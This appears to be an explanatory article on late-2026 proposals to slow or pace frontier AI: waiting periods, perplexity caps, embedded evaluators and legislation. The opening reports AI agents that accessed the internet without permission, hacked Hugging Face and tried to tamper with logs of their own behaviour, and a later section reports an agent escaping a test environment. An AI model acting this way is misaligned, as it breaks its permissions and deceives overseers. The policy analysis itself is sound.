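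Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their own behaviour. The economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

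Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so doing alignment research on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the faults researchers want to understand. He believes one or two extra years could now greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used that time for alignment.

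His plan has three parts, which need not happen strictly in order. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first part immediately.

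### What should governments do first?

Chan and colleagues want governments to start by learning what AI companies are doing internally, because companies use their most capable models themselves before anyone else sees them. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI workers. The spending data would help economists estimate r, the returns to research effort, which could currently be above or below 1. Companies would also report incidents and explain how they supervise their internal models.

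Some of this information is already public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI does, how well people can oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. But Chan and colleagues find voluntary reporting incomplete and uneven. Existing laws either don't properly cover the use of AI inside companies or don't specify what to report.

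The next priority is to develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion. A government could let a company continue automated research only if the company monitored it well enough, or limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. It could also arrange for data centres to pause particular research jobs in an emergency. Some tests would take place on networks with no outside connection, so that a model could not escape or send out its own code.

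The last priority is preparation. Chan and colleagues suggest emergency plans for mass unemployment, international instability and loss of control. They also want citizens and watchdogs to have capable AI of their own to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI by the state.

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among the co-authors, so these ideas have some support at the two companies the rules would affect most.

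### A waiting period for each new model

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also control the pace of frontier development and set a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without people. The speed limit would be a waiting period before a company could use a new frontier model to improve later ones.

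Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of this rule as an experiment. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, who cites Reuters, the law would be stricter, at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company wants the time mainly to improve alignment and protect the model from theft.

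A waiting period puts a floor under the generation time, the quantity that Ord found decisive for the shape of an explosion. If each generation had to wait for the last, the rules would allow:

| Waiting period | Most generations in a year | Generation that now takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | Up to 104 days |
| 60 days | 6 | Up to 150 days |
| 90 days | 4 | Up to 180 days |

A 90-day wait could halve today's pace, while a 14-day wait would hardly be noticeable. These are upper limits, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. A company might also avoid the rule by making many small improvements to an existing model and never declaring a new one.

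Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. In one of his scenarios, a runaway process needs six more generations of Claude. A 14-day wait for each generation would delay it by 84 days at most, while a 90-day wait for each would delay it by almost a year and a half, closer to the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

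### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made a different proposal on the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they ask for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Cognitive enhancement could therefore, in principle, allow more capable AI, though Altman and Brockman don't say how to measure growth in human abilities.

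Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where that limit would be. They also don't say who would check compliance or suggest a penalty for breaking the rules.

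Their preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had argued for it a week earlier and published OpenAI's own figures. A language model first learns by guessing the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. To calculate its perplexity, researchers look at the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

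perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gave the four correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, and call it the pretraining loss.

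Loss has advantages over benchmarks as a measure of AI progress. Once models get full marks on a benchmark, it can't measure further improvement, while OpenAI's loss figures go back to GPT-3.5 and have continued to fall. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that lower loss has gone along with better performance in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

### Kaplan's objections

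Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He publishes Anthropic's loss figures and offers to work on shared measures. He agrees that people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. Lorica reports Anthropic's view that a limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of that stage. They could also use the delay to find better ways to train models.

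Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable with little change in its loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. A company that reached its limit could therefore keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

Companies might also cheat by raising a model's perplexity while keeping it highly capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so the product in the formula is zero and the perplexity is infinite, which would make it the worst model in the world by this measure. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish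 from ordinary changes in training methods.

Any better training methods that companies found during a limit would go unused. If software efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, these methods would accumulate to a sixfold improvement over a one-year limit. A company that broke the rules, or a thief who stole its methods, could then catch up quickly. Larsen and colleagues accept this danger because the limit would still provide more time, and because governments might lift it gradually.

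They support the proposal despite these weaknesses, as a first standard that others could improve. Their most serious doubt is whether it would work for long. They find it plausible that further training could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That model could then probably help build still more capable AI without anyone breaking the limit on perplexity.

Another approach is to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose rules for which work should count. They exempt some narrow kinds of safety work and product development, and count most doubtful cases as capability research. Counting everything an AI company does would be simpler, but it would restrict safety research too. Such a limit on computing power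 would probably be harder to evade than a limit on perplexity, though somebody would have to settle many disputes over which work counts.

### How far have the proposals got?

The SAFE AI Act comes closest of any American draft bill to a legal speed limit on AI. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, reports that the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties.

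| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Improve internal controls, audits and board oversight | Six companies have signed, voluntarily |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders the access of an employee | Anthropic has begun working with some |
| Waiting period | Delay the use of new models to improve later ones | Anthropic waits 14 days, with no legal requirement |
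| Limits on perplexity | Stop progress at set levels until safeguards are ready | OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures but agreed no limit |
| SAFE AI Act | Allow legal limits on capability growth | A discussion draft with one Republican backer |

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the White House agreement, which dates from September.

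Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would start in July 2028. Chan and colleagues tentatively expect AI to handle research projects lasting several months by about then. In their worked example of an intelligence explosion, software becomes roughly 500 times as good in less than 18 months. Most of the Act could therefore take effect too late to slow these developments, unless Congress allowed the most urgent parts to start earlier.

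### Would rivals slow down too?

A company that slows down alone loses customers and influence to its competitors. In September OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Companies could share that burden by agreeing to slow down together, but Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

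Countries have the same problem, but with no government above them. Suppose one country is six months ahead and halves its pace, while its rival continues at full speed. The rival catches up after a year. The leader would need a five-year head start to go at half speed for ten years without being overtaken.

Whether one country can manage a delay alone depends on how long it has to last. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) believes that getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China refused to cooperate, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable,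 because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long alignment will take. Amodei seems to hope that it needs only another year or two, in which case a lead of that length might be enough. If Lifland is right that it will take longer, domestic speed limits would postpone the danger without giving researchers enough time to remove it.

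The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Chan and colleagues also propose joint warning signs, agreements against the most destabilising uses of AI, and research on how to verify those agreements. These measures could reduce the danger of a panicked attack even if neither country slowed down.

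### Could anyone check?

A limit is useful only if rivals can tell whether others are keeping to it. Large training runs need big data centres, which are hard to hide, but a better algorithm can fit on a laptop, and an agent that improves software looks much like any other program.

Evaluators embedded in AI companies could see more than outside inspectors. They could read internal plans, look at training data and question staff. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they supervise, and American nuclear plants have resident inspectors.

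METR's work at Anthropic shows both the promise and the limits of this arrangement. The evaluators had enough access to judge how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, but METR kept the right to say that material had been removed and whether important findings depended on it. That may be enough for a company to show good faith, but a rival that had slowed down in return would probably want more proof, and a foreign government certainly would.

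Anthropic has a legitimate reason for secrecy, since its methods could help competitors go faster. Evaluators could report secret details to a regulator and publish only whether the company had stayed within the limit, though everyone would then have to trust the regulator.

### Could governments abuse the power to slow AI?

A law meant to prevent a dangerous concentration of power could create one if it were badly designed. Chan and colleagues give the example of a law that lets a government slow research at every company except one it favours. That company would gain a lead, and the government might gain privileged access to the best AI.

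A fixed rule is harder to abuse than a general power to intervene. A 90-day waiting period for every model above a published threshold leaves officials little room for favouritism, whereas a power to decide when safeguards are "adequate" leaves them a lot. Most of the 2026 proposals involve a judgement of that kind. However, companies can study fixed rules and find ways round them.

Governments also develop and use AI. A law that bound companies but exempted the army could move the fastest research into the army, where the public would see least of it. Courts and legislatures would need evaluators who don't answer to the officials who use the models.

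### What would the delay cost?

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A delay would mean that many people who are ill now die before a cure arrives, as his father did.

Suppose AI medicine would eventually prevent a fifth of the 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites. Each month of delay would then lead to roughly a million deaths. In a world of more than eight billion people, a month's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.012 percentage points. A 25-year halt to allow time for enhancing people would have to lower the risk by nearly four percentage points and also make up for the state risk during the wait.

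These estimates treat all deaths as equal and leave out future generations. Counting those generations would strengthen the case for caution. If superintelligence could also reverse ageing, as Bostrom hopes, delay would do several times more harm. A month's delay would still be easy to justify if researchers used it well.

Slowing general AI needn't slow medicine by the same amount. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could fund safety research and AI-assisted treatments for neglected diseases through prizes, tax incentives and access to computing power. Westover and Sheffield's exemption for narrow products could let some medical work continue under a limit. This would be a modest form of differential development, and governments could begin it now, which they couldn't do with enhancing people first.
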